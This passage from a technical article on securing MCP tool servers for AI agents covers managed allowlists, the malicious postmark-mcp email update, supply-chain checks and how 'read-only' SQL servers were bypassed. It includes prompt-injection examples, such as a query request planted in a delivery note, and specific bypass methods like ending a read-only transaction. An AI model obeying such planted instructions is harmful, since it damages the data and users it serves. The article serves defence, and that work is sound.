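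Neither a developer's own settings nor a project's server definitions can loosen these rules. VS Code checks commands and URLs again after filling in any variables. A developer can't bypass the rules by changing the command behind an approved label, because the new command still has to match.

Claude Code uses the same setting names, but its protection is weaker by default. It merges the allowlists from every level of settings, including the user's own, so a user can add servers to the company's list. To prevent this, an administrator has to turn on another setting, `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`.

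Copilot's administrators can let teams set their own allowlists. When GitHub (2026) introduced team settings in August, it said that someone in several teams gets the least restrictive value for each setting. This avoids blocking a server that one of their teams needs, but adding someone to a team can also widen what their agent may run in all their work.

When the registry and the managed list disagree, VS Code 1.145 and later follows the managed list for servers that the editor itself manages. It permits a listed server even if it is missing from the registry, and blocks an unlisted server even if it is in the registry.

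Coverage still varies between clients. The managed lists first worked in the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and VS Code, and GitHub (2026) added JetBrains code editors on 18 August. In cloud sessions, the lists don't apply to servers that a repository defines in a custom agent profile, a file that sets up a specialised agent. GitHub suggests using the cloud firewall to block the domains those servers need.

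VS Code can also run the Claude and Codex agents, which can't enforce Copilot's managed settings. By default, VS Code disables both when managed settings apply. From version 1.147, an administrator can allow them again, but Microsoft warns that their sessions then run without the managed MCP controls. An administrator therefore can't assume that an allowlist tested in one client works in the others.

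### When the host cannot get the list

A network failure can leave a host without the allowlist. The host must then either fail closed, blocking servers it can't check, or let them run unchecked.

If a machine can't reach the registry, Amp fails closed and blocks every MCP server the machine would otherwise start. When a company keeps its registry on a private network, machines on that network can still check and start local servers. But Amp's website checks the remote servers that developers add in its settings, and it blocks all of them because it can't reach the registry.

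Copilot's registry policy can fail open in VS Code. From version 1.145, the editor keeps the last policy it received if a later request fails. But if the first request fails on a new machine, there is no saved policy and the registry doesn't restrict anything. Signing out or switching accounts deletes the saved policy, so a failed request after that can also leave the machine unrestricted. Microsoft recommends a separate device policy for companies that need a restriction even when the request fails.

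The managed settings are stricter. Copilot blocks servers when the configuration is malformed or can't be verified. It normally keeps a downloaded copy for an hour and can fall back on an older one if a download fails. An administrator can instead require a fresh download at startup, and VS Code then blocks Copilot's features until the download succeeds. For this requirement to cover the first startup too, the company has to deliver it through device management or a file on the machine, because a client can't apply a downloaded rule before downloading it. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* points out that machines that never receive the file are unrestricted.

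For a coding agent, failing closed seems the better default, because a developer who loses her tools for an afternoon can do the work later, whereas an unapproved server may already have copied the company's code. The risk is that a registry outage can stop every developer's servers at once. Saved copies reduce that disruption, but an offline machine may then keep running a local server that the company has withdrawn.

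### Approving a server without approving all its tools

Copilot's two lists control whether a server may run, but their rules can't apply to individual tools. If the order server offers both `find_order` and `delete_order`, a registry record that permits only `find_order` has no effect unless some program enforces it on each call.

JFrog, which sells software for managing code packages, has its own MCP registry. According to JFrog's *Configure Tool Policies*, an administrator can write an allowlist or a denylist of tools for each approved server, and Agent Guard, a program on the developer's machine, applies it. An "Allow all tools" option approves the server's current tools and any that the supplier adds later.

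Administrators can enter exact tool names or patterns. In one of JFrog's examples, the pattern `^get_.*` permits every tool whose name begins with `get_`, such as `get_user`, but not `delete_user`. JFrog recommends patterns partly because they keep working after minor updates to a server's tools.

A pattern checks only the name the supplier gave a tool, which may not reflect everything the tool does. For example, `^get_.*` would match a tool called `get_or_create_customer` even though it can add a record. The `^` restricts the match to the start of the name. Without it, a search for `get_` anywhere in a name would also find `forget_customer`, which might well delete a customer's record.

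Patterns are even riskier in a denylist. JFrog's example, `.*delete.*`, blocks any tool with "delete" in its name and permits the rest, including `remove_order` and `cancel_all`. In either kind of list, a pattern also applies to tools added in later updates, so it can permit a new tool without anyone reading its description.

An allowlist of exact names avoids these mistakes. A new or renamed tool stays blocked until somebody reviews it. This adds work after some updates, but an agent rarely needs a new tool on the day it appears. The shop still needs to pin the server's version where it can. A list of names also can't separate reading from writing within a single tool such as `run_query`, which might read orders or delete them depending on the query.

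## An approved email tool that turned malicious: postmark-mcp

An allowlist of exact names controls which tools an agent can call, but a supplier can change a tool's code without changing its name. This happened in September 2025, when an update to postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, began copying users' outgoing messages to an outside address.

Postmark delivers email for other companies' applications. It had written an MCP server and put the code on GitHub, but had not published a package on npm. According to Koi, the security company that exposed the theft, someone copied Postmark's code and published it on npm under the same name. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put an extra address in the blind-copy (BCC) field, where the other recipients can't see it.

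Koi contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept forwarding mail until users removed them.

postmark-mcp was clean for about two days before it turned malicious, far less than the months for which Koi warns a tool can stay legitimate. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, and the package was gone by 25 September. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* also dates the malicious update to 17 September. Unless installs were concentrated in the first two days, most people who installed the newest version during those ten days would have received the malicious code from the start.

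### Downloads and stolen emails

Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week. The Hacker News (2025) gave a total of 1,643, which is plausible for a package online for ten days. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because one machine can download a package several times and the total includes the clean versions.

Koi estimated that postmark-mcp copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but acknowledged that this was a guess. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that these represented 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* gives the starting figure as 15,000 users, which is probably a mistake, because 20% of that would be 3,000, not 300.

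In version 1.0.18, whose code Snyk printed in full, only one of the server's two tools for sending mail, `sendEmail`, adds the hidden recipient. In at least that version, emails that an agent sent with `sendEmailWithTemplate` went only to the intended address, although Koi wrote that the server copied every email.

### Conflicting accounts of the publisher

The npm account that published the package, phanpak, had 31 other packages. Koi describes its owner as a software engineer from Paris with a real name and a respectable GitHub profile, and asks why a legitimate developer would turn on his users. Postmark says a malicious actor impersonated the company and built trust over 15 versions before adding the backdoor. The timing fits Postmark's account better, since 15 versions in two days look more like preparation than a change of heart.

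NopalCyber's *Malicious postmark-mcp npm Package Allows Email Exfiltration via MCP Ecosystem* (2025) gives a third version, in which someone had taken over the phanpak account. Koi thought the domain receiving the emails was another of the developer's projects, which makes a takeover less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The package's author field added to the confusion by naming Jabal Torres, the Postmark employee who created the genuine server. The publisher had presumably copied the field along with the code. Publishers can enter any name in that field, so a reviewer should check which npm account published a package.

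### Why the tool call looked correct

Suppose the shop's agent had used postmark-mcp to confirm the refund for the broken mug. It would have called `sendEmail` with the customer's address, a subject and a short text. None of the tool's eight arguments was a BCC address. Even if the shop had tightened the schema to accept only the customer's address as the recipient, the call would still have passed, because the agent had filled in every value correctly.

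A supervisor approving the email would have seen the right recipient and a harmless message, because the tool added the hidden recipient after it received the approved call. It then returned a success message with the visible recipient and the subject, so neither the model nor a person reading the agent's log would have noticed anything wrong.

Restricting the server's network access wouldn't have helped much either. The server had to reach Postmark's service to send any email, and Postmark delivered both copies of each message. Snyk advised users to block the thief's domain on their own networks, but that would not stop a copy sent from Postmark's computers. The extra recipient did appear in the users' email logs.

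### Checks on the package

Because the malicious change was inside the tool, the useful checks are those that control which code runs. The simplest is pinning the package to a specific version. A host pinned to 1.0.15 would have kept running clean code, but a developer who first installed the package on 18 September and pinned the newest version would have pinned a malicious one.

Pinning a server also doesn't pin its dependencies. The package file for postmark-mcp listed five other packages and accepted a range of versions for each. A lockfile prevents unnoticed changes by recording the exact version and content hash of every package in an installation, including the dependencies of dependencies. Many MCP servers run without a lockfile. Developers often start them with `npx`, which doesn't add them to a project, so they appear in no dependency file, as Help Net Security's *AI coding agents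 are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) points out.

If the shop stores a hash of the package files it reviewed, it can detect a different file under the same version number, perhaps on a compromised mirror. In this case the malicious code came with a new version number, so a hash would have added little protection beyond pinning the version.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key or identity signed a file. Sigstore, an open-source project, lets publishers sign with short-lived certificates tied to a login, so they don't have to guard a key for years. Build provenance is a signed record of the source repository and build process that produced a package. The SLSA framework defines what this record should contain and how far a user can rely on it.

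Which signatures a company accepts matters more than whether a package is signed. phanpak could have passed a rule that accepted any valid signature by signing the malicious release. A rule that accepted only packages built from Postmark's own repository would have refused all of phanpak's versions, including the clean ones. The scan of version 1.0.18 in ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* found no declared source repository.

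Provenance also helps when a package contains malicious code that isn't in its public source. In July 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of jscrambler, a tool developers use when building software. *Compromised jscrambler 8.14.0 npm Release Drops Rust Infostealer During Install* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the added files were not in the project's public source, and that someone had published the release directly to npm under a genuine maintainer's account. A company that required provenance from the project's normal build would have rejected it.

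An attacker who gets inside the build process can defeat this check. In May 2026, an attacker did this at TanStack, which makes widely used JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious packages with valid provenance. SLSA (2026) explains that the attacker's code ran during a release and took a login token from the build machine's memory. The provenance records correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow. The security company StepSecurity says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* that provenance identifies the pipeline that built a package but doesn't show that the pipeline behaved properly.

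A bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a piece of software. It shows which machines need attention once somebody reports a malicious package, but it can't identify one before then. An inventory tool could match packages against Snyk's advisory, *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025), but this appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious update. An inventory built only from dependency files would also miss any copy that a developer ran with `npx`.

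Checking the publisher would have been the easiest defence. Postmark had no npm package at the time, so anyone who looked for one in its documentation would have found nothing. It has since released an official package, `@activecampaign/postmark-mcp`. ActiveCampaign is Postmark's parent company, and `@activecampaign` is an npm scope, a prefix under which only its owner can publish. Names without a scope remain easy to imitate. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, describes a June 2026 package that used the unscoped name of an official server for the Postgres database.

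A genuine publisher can also lose control of its account or build system. Postman, an unrelated company, makes tools for testing software interfaces. OSV lists three versions of its MCP server as malicious, though they were published under Postman's own scope. In September 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of MemTensor's memory plugin for AI agents from an account that had made its earlier legitimate releases. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* repeats advice from Socket, the company that reported the attack, to pin the last safe version. A company that had already pinned that version would not have installed the malware.

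A waiting period prevents any release from being installed until it has been public for a set number of days. It works when someone else examines the release in the meantime. Socket flagged the malicious jscrambler release six minutes after publication, so even a one-day wait would have been enough. For postmark-mcp, a seven-day wait would have ended on 24 September, a day before Koi published its report. By the end of a fourteen-day wait, the package would no longer have been available.

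| Check | Effect on the postmark-mcp theft | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version, or a lockfile | Stopped it, but only for users on 1.0.15 or earlier | A pin on 1.0.16 or later preserved the malicious code |
| Content hash | Stopped it on the same condition | The hash of a clean version would not match the new files |
| Any valid signature | Nothing | The thief could sign the package |
| Provenance from Postmark's repository | Stopped it | phanpak could not produce a record of Postmark's build |
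| Bill of materials | Only showed where the package was installed | The first reports came eight days after the update |
| Publisher verification | Stopped it | Postmark had published no npm package |
| Seven-day wait | Delayed it | The wait ended a day before Koi's report |
| Fourteen-day wait | Stopped it | The package had gone from npm by then |

These are results for a company that applied each check before installing the package, and they assume that it had no other protection.

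### Remote servers and changed tool definitions

The user has no package to pin with a remote server, so the host can check only the tool definitions it receives. On every connection, it can hash each tool's definition and block the tool if the hash differs from the one in the registry record. It should put the fields in a fixed order before hashing, so that reordering them doesn't change the hash. This check catches a new argument, or an instruction to the model inserted into the description.

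*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), short for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, proposes adding such checks to MCP. The supplier signs each tool definition, including its version number and the permissions the tool needs. The host verifies the signature with the supplier's public key, then compares the definition with the one the user approved. The user must approve each new version. If the version is the same but the definition's hash has changed, the host records possible tampering and asks the user to approve it again. Whether the host allows an older version depends on its own policy.

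The signature makes it hard for a stranger to imitate a supplier's tool, provided the host has the right public key. ETDI is weaker against a dishonest supplier. Bhatt and colleagues describe a desktop wallpaper tool whose supplier later alters the server's code to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them. The supplier doesn't change the version number, to avoid a new approval. If the name, description, schema and permissions also stay the same, the old signature and hash remain valid.

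Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the definition also include a hash of the tool's API contract, a machine-readable description of the requests and responses that the service behind the tool supports. A supplier that changed the contract would have to issue a new version. But code can change while the contract stays the same, as happened with postmark-mcp. According to Snyk, the only notable code change between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 was the hidden recipient. The definition of `sendEmail` would therefore have had the same hash before and after the theft began.

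A host also can't rely on the version number that a server reports. Version 1.0.18 of postmark-mcp on npm still reported its version to hosts as 1.0.0.

Hashing definitions is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and detects changes to what the model would read. ETDI as a whole is more demanding. Suppliers would have to protect their signing keys, hosts would have to add the checks, and users would face repeated approval requests, which they may learn to click through.

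With a remote server, the shop still has to decide which supplier to trust with the data. A sensible choice is a server run by the company that already handles the data. If the shop's email company also runs the MCP server, no additional company can read the messages.

### The cost of staying on an old version

Pinning keeps out good updates as well as bad ones. Glow Labs, a security research group, studied coding sessions in which AI agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. It found four serious vulnerabilities in a set of reference servers from Anthropic, according to Help Net Security. The worst was in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker could use a prompt injection to make it start any program on the user's machine, although the user had approved only web browsing.

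Nobody will fix these flaws in the original repository, which the maintainers archived in May 2025. Yet Glow Labs counted more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025. As with postmark-mcp, the number of downloads doesn't show how many people are at risk, and Help Net Security reported no known attacks through the flaws. But the download count does suggest that old, vulnerable code is a much more common problem than a malicious update.

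A company that pins a maintained server to one version and then forgets about it is in much the same position as a user of an abandoned server. Vulnerability scanners may not warn the company, because the four flaws have no CVE numbers, the public identifiers that many scanners look up. Pinning can also delay fixes to a server's dependencies. Postmark explains in its account of the official server's first year that the server now pins its three dependencies to exact versions. This prevents unexpected changes, but when one of those dependencies needs a security fix, users have to wait for Postmark to release a new version of the server.

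The waiting period should have an exception for security fixes, but the reviewer should read what changed before installing one, because an attacker can call a malicious release a security fix. Someone who compared postmark-mcp 1.0.15 with 1.0.16 would have found a single new line containing an unfamiliar email address. The malicious jscrambler release contained a 7.8-megabyte file of compressed programs, which is much harder to read, but its unexplained appearance would have been reason enough to wait.

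### Malware that runs before the first tool call

Postmark-mcp turned malicious after it had been approved, but the servers in a campaign reported in December 2026 were malicious from the first run, so pinning their version would not have protected users. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for two cryptocurrency exchanges. Users copied the code from GitHub and told their coding agents to start it. When Apiiro, the security company that investigated, tried this on an isolated Windows machine, the server downloaded an encrypted program about 18 seconds into its first run, before the agent had called any tool. When a user copied a cryptocurrency address, one component of the malware replaced it with the attackers' own.

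An approval prompt for a tool call would have come too late. Pinning the copied code would not have helped either, because it was malicious from the beginning. A hash of the repository would not have covered the program the code downloaded. Scanners that check only packages would have missed these servers, which were never distributed through a package registry.

The projects looked popular and busy. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch of fake accounts. A bot had written nearly all the updates. One of the attackers' repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches a developer might plausibly make on GitHub.

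A host can stop this attack by refusing to start any server that isn't on the company's list, as long as the list identifies the server's code and not just a label or a generic launch command. A reviewer still has to examine each server before it goes on the list. Starting a malicious server is enough to run its malware, so the reviewer should use an isolated machine with no passwords, keys or wallets.

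## Read-only database tools that could be made to write

A tool from an honest supplier can also do more than its label indicates, even if no one has tampered with it. Database query tools for agents are a common example. Suppliers offer many of them as read-only, so a company may approve one without the conditions it would attach to a write tool, such as a supervisor's approval. Since 2025, researchers have published ways to make many of these tools change or delete data.

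### A transaction that a query could end

One of Anthropic's reference MCP servers connected agents to a Postgres database. An agent could list the tables, inspect their structure and run queries, but it was not supposed to change anything.

Suppose the shop gives its managers an agent with this server, and one of them asks how often customers gave each reason for a refund. The model writes a query in SQL, the language most databases use, and puts it in the tool's only argument:

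```json
{
  "name": "query",
  "arguments": {
    "sql": "SELECT reason, count(*) FROM refunds GROUP BY reason"
  }
}
```

An argument schema is little help here. It can require `sql` to be text, but a query that counts refunds and a command that deletes them are both text.

The server relied on the database instead. A transaction is a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all, and Postgres lets a program declare one read-only. Postgres then refuses commands that would change stored data until the transaction ends. According to Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), the server handled each call in five steps:

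1. It took a database connection from a pool that successive calls shared.
2. It started a read-only transaction.
3. It sent the model's SQL to Postgres.
4. It put the resulting rows into its reply.
5. It cancelled the transaction and returned the connection to the pool.

This worked as long as the argument contained a single statement. If the model sent only a command to delete every table, Postgres refused it. But the library that the server used to communicate with Postgres accepted several statements in one string, and one of them could be the command that ends a transaction. Postgres ran any statements after that without the read-only restriction. The server's later attempt to cancel the transaction had no effect because the transaction had already ended. Datadog deleted all the tables in a test database this way.

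An attacker didn't need direct access to the server. In Datadog's example, someone using a chatbot pretends to be preparing a database migration and asks it to run a particular query unchanged. An attacker could also put the same request in a delivery note as a prompt injection.

Datadog's patch makes the server send each query as a prepared statement. Postgres accepts only one statement at a time in this form, so a query can't end the transaction and then run more commands. The patch also makes the server close the connection after each call instead of returning it to the pool.

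The second change deals with database connection settings that outlast a call, such as the maximum time a query may run. In the original server, a caller who had ended the transaction could change that limit, and the next caller on the same connection would inherit it. Datadog cut the limit to one millisecond, which made any slower query fail. The pool discarded a connection only after ten seconds without use, so on a busy server the bad setting could have lasted a long time.

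### A fix that was never released

The first release, on 19 November 2024, contained the flaw. A researcher reported it eight days later through HackerOne, a service for reporting vulnerabilities. Datadog found it independently and reported it on 1 April 2025, with a patch. Datadog also sent the patch to Zed Industries, which makes a code editor and maintained its own copy of the server. Zed released a fixed version the same day.

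Anthropic fixed the server's source code on 29 May, six months after the first report, and archived the project that day, but it didn't publish the fixed code as a package. When Datadog wrote about the flaw on 21 August, npm and Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software, still offered the vulnerable version. The npm package had about 21,000 downloads a week and the Docker version about 1,000, although the server had been deprecated since 10 July.

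Updating would not have helped these users, because the newest version on npm was vulnerable too. They had to move to Zed's copy or another server. A company that keeps a registry of approved tools should probably remove a tool when its maintainers archive it, even if nobody has reported a flaw.

### The same problem in 2026

In September 2026, AWS published three bulletins about database servers it offers as open-source packages. Companies install these servers themselves and choose which database account each one uses.

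AWS's Postgres server checked each query against a list of forbidden inputs. The list was incomplete, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), so a crafted query could change data that the agent was only meant to read. An attacker could do this without logging in, by placing the SQL in material that a legitimate user then submitted to the server.

Another flaw in the same component could let an attacker run commands on the database machine. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) attributes this to a Postgres statement that passes data to another program. The attack worked in the server's default read-only mode, but only if the company ran Postgres on its own machines and the agent's account had full administrative rights or a specific right to start programs. Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws.

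AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reports that an attacker could use comments to bypass the read-only check in AWS's MySQL server. A comment is a note inside a query that the database normally skips. The bulletin doesn't explain how the bypass worked, but comments often cause trouble for text filters because the filter and the database may ignore different parts of the text. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.0.23.

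ProxySQL, a program that manages connections between applications and MySQL databases, had a similar flaw in an MCP tool called `run_sql_readonly`. According to Sawicki in *CVE-2026-48774*, the tool accepted a query if it began with a permitted word, such as SELECT, and contained nothing from a fixed list of forbidden text. The tool then sent the whole query over a connection that allowed several statements in one string, so a query could begin with a harmless read and continue with a command missing from the list.

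Sawicki used this to rename a table in three successive releases. The tool returned only the first statement's result, so its response looked like that of an ordinary read. The next query failed because the tool had left the second result unread on a shared connection, but someone investigating the error might not have suspected a write. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and version 4.0.9 fixes it. An attacker needed access to ProxySQL's MCP address. If the company hadn't set up authentication, anyone who could reach that address over the network had access.

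Flaws of this kind appear to be common. Hildebrand (2026), in *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, examined 19 SQL servers offered as read-only and found vulnerabilities in 18, each within 30 minutes. One researcher's sample of 19 can't establish the rate among all such servers, but the short time suggests most of the flaws were easy to find.

Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, counts 14 vulnerable servers in a series Hildebrand had published on the subject in July. The servers had three kinds of flaw. Some used a denylist with gaps, such as one that missed a command for changing a database user's password. Others accepted several statements at once, or a write hidden in a query that began like a read. A third group inserted a tool's arguments directly into SQL text, so a value meant as data could contain commands.

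Vivek adds that Hildebrand ran arbitrary code through at least one Postgres server, and that the 14 included the official server for MariaDB, a database derived from MySQL. That server's documentation, *MCP MariaDB Server*, lists "safe, read-only SQL queries" among its features. Vivek's details are less certain than Hildebrand's own count of 18 out of 19, because the article is second-hand, appears on the site of a company that sells database software, and dates Datadog's study to April 2026, eight months too late.

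### Four places to enforce read-only access

A keyword filter is the easiest check to write, but like any denylist it lets through whatever its author forgot to list. It also blocks legitimate queries. If it refuses any text that contains "update", a manager can't query a column called `updated_at`, and if it refuses "drop", she can't count the delivery notes that contain "drop parcel next door". A developer may shorten the list to reduce such errors and so let more writes through.

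An SQL parser is more reliable because it breaks the query into its grammatical parts. It can count the statements, find a write nested inside a read, and recognise that a word in quotation marks isn't a command. Sawicki recommends using one to authorize every statement separately. The parser has to follow the same rules as the database, or the two may interpret a query differently.

A SELECT query can change data by calling a database function, which is a piece of code stored in the database. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025) describes this problem in a server from ExecuteAutomation that checked only whether a query began with "select". Parsing the query to confirm that it was a SELECT would not have fixed this, because even a correct parser can't tell from a function's name what the function does.

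A parser that checks function names against an allowlist has to look inside every expression. AI2sql's *Your "Read-Only" Database MCP Probably Isn't* reports that a popular Postgres server inspected only the outermost function calls, a flaw disclosed in mid-2026. AI2sql is a vendor in this market, but the mistake is plausible because ordinary queries often nest functions.

The database enforces a read-only transaction while running the query. Postgres also applies the restriction inside functions, so a function that tries to update a table fails. But the restriction lasts only as long as the transaction, which is why a query could escape it in Anthropic's server. Postgres also defines writes narrowly. Passing query results to another program doesn't change a table, so a read-only transaction would not have blocked the statement behind AWS's command-execution flaw.

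The fourth place is the database account that the MCP server logs in with. The database checks whether that account has permission before a query reads or changes a table.

| Place | What it checks | How queries got past it | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Words in the query | Missing entries and comments in AWS's servers; a second statement in ProxySQL | Catching the model's own mistakes |
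| SQL parser | Number and type of statements | Functions that have side effects | Refusing multiple statements and hidden writes |
| Read-only transaction | Changes to stored data while it lasts | A statement that ended it in Anthropic's server | Blocking writes inside functions |
| Account permissions | Each use of a table or other object | Accounts with more rights than the task needs | Limiting the damage when the other checks fail |

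### Why the account is the effective boundary

AWS calls its MySQL server's read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and the permissions of the configured user "the effective boundary". A filter or parser has to predict what the database will do with a statement, and if it predicts wrongly, the database runs the statement with whatever rights the account has. Permissions don't depend on a prediction, because the database checks them against the operation it is about to carry out.

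If Anthropic's server had logged in with a read-only account, a query that ended the transaction could not have deleted the tables. ProxySQL's tool could rename a table only because its account had permission to do so.

For a read-only agent on Postgres, AWS recommends a dedicated account that can connect to the database, use the necessary schemas (named groups of tables) and read from them, with read-only transactions set for the account. The shop might create one like this:

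```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_reader LOGIN;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO shop_reader;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA sales TO shop_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON sales.orders, sales.refunds TO shop_reader;
ALTER ROLE shop_reader SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
ALTER ROLE shop_reader SET statement_timeout = '5s';
```

The `GRANT` lines work as an allowlist. The account can read only two of the shop's tables, unless somebody has given all accounts access to others.

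The last two lines, which make transactions read-only and stop a query after five seconds, are weaker because they only set defaults for a session, which the session can change. They protect against a program that forgets to set a restriction, but not against a caller who deliberately removes it. Tiger Data, which hosts Postgres databases, offers a stricter version. Its *Best practices for AI agents* describes an "immutable" read-only mode for sessions, in which the database server rejects writes.

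A restricted account takes some work to set up and maintain. Tiger Data warns that a read-only account created with its tool gets "permission denied" on every query until somebody grants it access to tables. A developer in a hurry may instead connect the agent with an administrator's account, which works immediately. AWS advises against this because administrator accounts can ignore rules about which rows a user may see, read stored credentials and end other users' sessions. On MySQL, AWS also advises withholding the FILE privilege, which lets an account read and write files on the database machine, unless the agent needs it.

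AWS's position could be taken to mean that a faulty read-only check is the customer's problem. Sawicki rejects that argument for ProxySQL. A caller with access to `run_sql_readonly` had permission to read, and the tool let that caller write, whatever the limits of the account behind it. Sawicki's view seems right, especially for agents, because a write made through a read tool may also skip the approval step. The supplier should fix the check, and the customer should still choose an account that would make a failure harmless.

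### What a read-only account can still do

Limiting an account to reading tables doesn't limit which functions it can call. By default, Postgres lets every account run a newly created function, and a developer can set a function to run with its owner's rights. If someone at the shop wrote a function that way to close old orders, `shop_reader` could change the orders table by calling it, provided the account could use the function's schema. *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check*, an anonymous review of three servers, lists such functions as the remaining gap in the only server that parsed SQL properly. A read-only transaction would stop the change, so it's worth using one alongside a restricted account. The shop should also revoke access to functions the agent doesn't need.

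Some built-in functions affect other users without changing any table. In the test described in the OSV advisory, one query ended another that had been set to run for five minutes. A read-only transaction wouldn't prevent this. Postgres normally lets an account end other sessions that use the same account, so if all the managers' agents log in as `shop_reader`, one agent could interrupt the others. Giving each user a separate account reduces the problem.

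Restricting the account doesn't prevent one call from affecting the next on a shared connection either. Datadog Security Labs points out that least privilege alone would not have stopped its one-millisecond attack, because changing a connection's time limit requires no special permission. Running each query as a single statement and then closing the connection prevents one call from affecting the next. Closing the connection also releases certain Postgres locks that a query can take by calling a function and that remain after the transaction ends.

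Shared settings matter even more when several customers have data in the same tables. Some applications store the current customer's identity in a connection setting, which the database uses to decide which rows to show. If the setting remains when the connection passes to another customer, that customer may see the wrong rows. Vivek recommends a form of the setting that expires with the transaction, and says the application should take the customer's identity from the login, not from an argument the model fills in. This may not be enough if the agent can write arbitrary SQL, because a query could change the setting. A separate database account for each customer is safer, but hard to manage with thousands of customers.

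A read-only query can also overload the database. If a query doesn't specify how two large tables are related, Postgres may combine every row of one with every row of the other. The five-second limit would stop this query. If the server accepts one statement per call and opens a new connection each time, a caller can't raise the limit in one statement and run a longer query in the next. But many short queries can overload the database too, so Vivek also recommends limiting the number of queries from each customer. Tiger Data suggests connecting agents to a read replica, a copy that receives changes from the main database and answers queries separately. A bad query might then slow down the managers' reports, but customers could still place orders.

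None of these measures restricts who can use the server. Akamai, a security and web delivery company, found flaws in several database MCP servers, including missing authentication and unsafe handling of SQL input. One flaw, in the server for the Apache Pinot database, received the maximum severity score of 10. If anyone on the network can call the shop's server, a read-only account still lets them read every order. Even an authorised agent can pass what it reads to the wrong person, as a later case involving GitHub's MCP server shows.

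Much of this risk comes from letting the caller write the whole query. Datadog notes that developers of conventional applications normally write the SQL in advance and let users supply only certain values. The shop could likewise offer named operations for its managers' routine questions, such as one that counts refunds by reason, and allow arbitrary SQL only for the few people who need it.

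## Named operations instead of free text: Microsoft's SQL MCP Server

In April 2026 Microsoft announced SQL MCP Server, a database server for agents that accepts no SQL from the model. The model specifies a table, columns and a condition, and the server builds the query. The server is free and open source, and it works with Postgres and MySQL as well as Microsoft's own databases, according to Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026).

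An administrator chooses what the server exposes by listing tables, views and stored procedures in a configuration file. A view is a saved query that behaves like a table, and a stored procedure is a routine that the database stores and runs. Microsoft calls each listed item an entity.

### From a tool call to a query

The server has the same seven tools however many tables the database has. According to Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server*, an agent calls `describe_entities` to find out what it may use. `read_records` fetches rows, and `aggregate_records` counts, adds up or averages them. `create_record`, `update_record` and `delete_record` change data, and `execute_entity` runs a stored procedure. No tool creates or drops tables. An update or deletion needs the row's primary key, the value that identifies it, so one call to either tool can't empty a table.

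Suppose the shop keeps its refunds in SQL Server, and a manager asks for the five largest refunds for late deliveries. The model calls `read_records` with these arguments:

```json
{
  "entity": "Refunds",
  "select": "order_id,amount_cents",
  "filter": "reason eq 'late'",
  "orderby": ["amount_cents desc"],
  "first": 5
}
```

The server checks that the agent may read this entity and these fields, then builds a query like this one:

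```sql
SELECT TOP (5) [order_id], [amount_cents]
FROM [sales].[refunds]
WHERE [reason] = @param0
ORDER BY [amount_cents] DESC;
```

The server sends the word "late" separately, as the value of `@param0`, and the database only compares it with the `reason` column. If the model put an SQL command there instead, the database would search for refunds with that text as their reason and find none.

The `filter` argument is still free text, but in a much smaller language than SQL. It consists mostly of comparisons joined by "and" and "or", and the server translates it instead of passing it on. Unless the translation has a bug, the model therefore can't end a transaction or add a second statement the way callers did with the read-only tools.

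Microsoft's *Considering NL2SQL?* (2026) treats wrong answers as a greater concern than deleted tables. It argues that security policies can prevent most deletions, whereas nobody looks for a backup after a query returns a plausible but false figure. A database's structure often doesn't record the rules for using it, such as which version of an imported row counts. A model may also write different queries for the same question. With SQL MCP Server, a developer can put such a rule into a view once, and identical requests produce identical queries.

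The model can still make the wrong request. Microsoft's *What questions will you ask your data agent?* (2 March 2026) includes a question about the customer with the most revenue "over the past 12 months". The sample request filters for orders since 1 January 2025, which was 14 months before the post. The server would translate this request faithfully, so it could name the wrong customer. But a manager who can't read SQL has a better chance of noticing the date in a short request than in a long query.

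### Roles and defaults

An administrator grants permissions to roles, separately for each entity. For the shop's support agent, the entry for orders might look like this:

```json
{
  "role": "support",
  "actions": [{
    "action": "read",
    "fields": { "include": ["order_id", "status", "total_cents"] },
    "policy": { "database": "@item.customer_id eq @claims.userId" }
  }]
}
```

An agent in this role can read three fields of an order, but not the delivery note, where a customer could plant instructions. The `policy` line limits the agent to the logged-in customer's orders. Because the role may only read, `describe_entities` lists only that operation for orders, and the server rejects any others.

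According to Microsoft, the server evaluates each request in a single role, so it doesn't combine permissions from several roles. It ignores any table that the configuration doesn't list, and no one can access a listed entity until an administrator grants permission.

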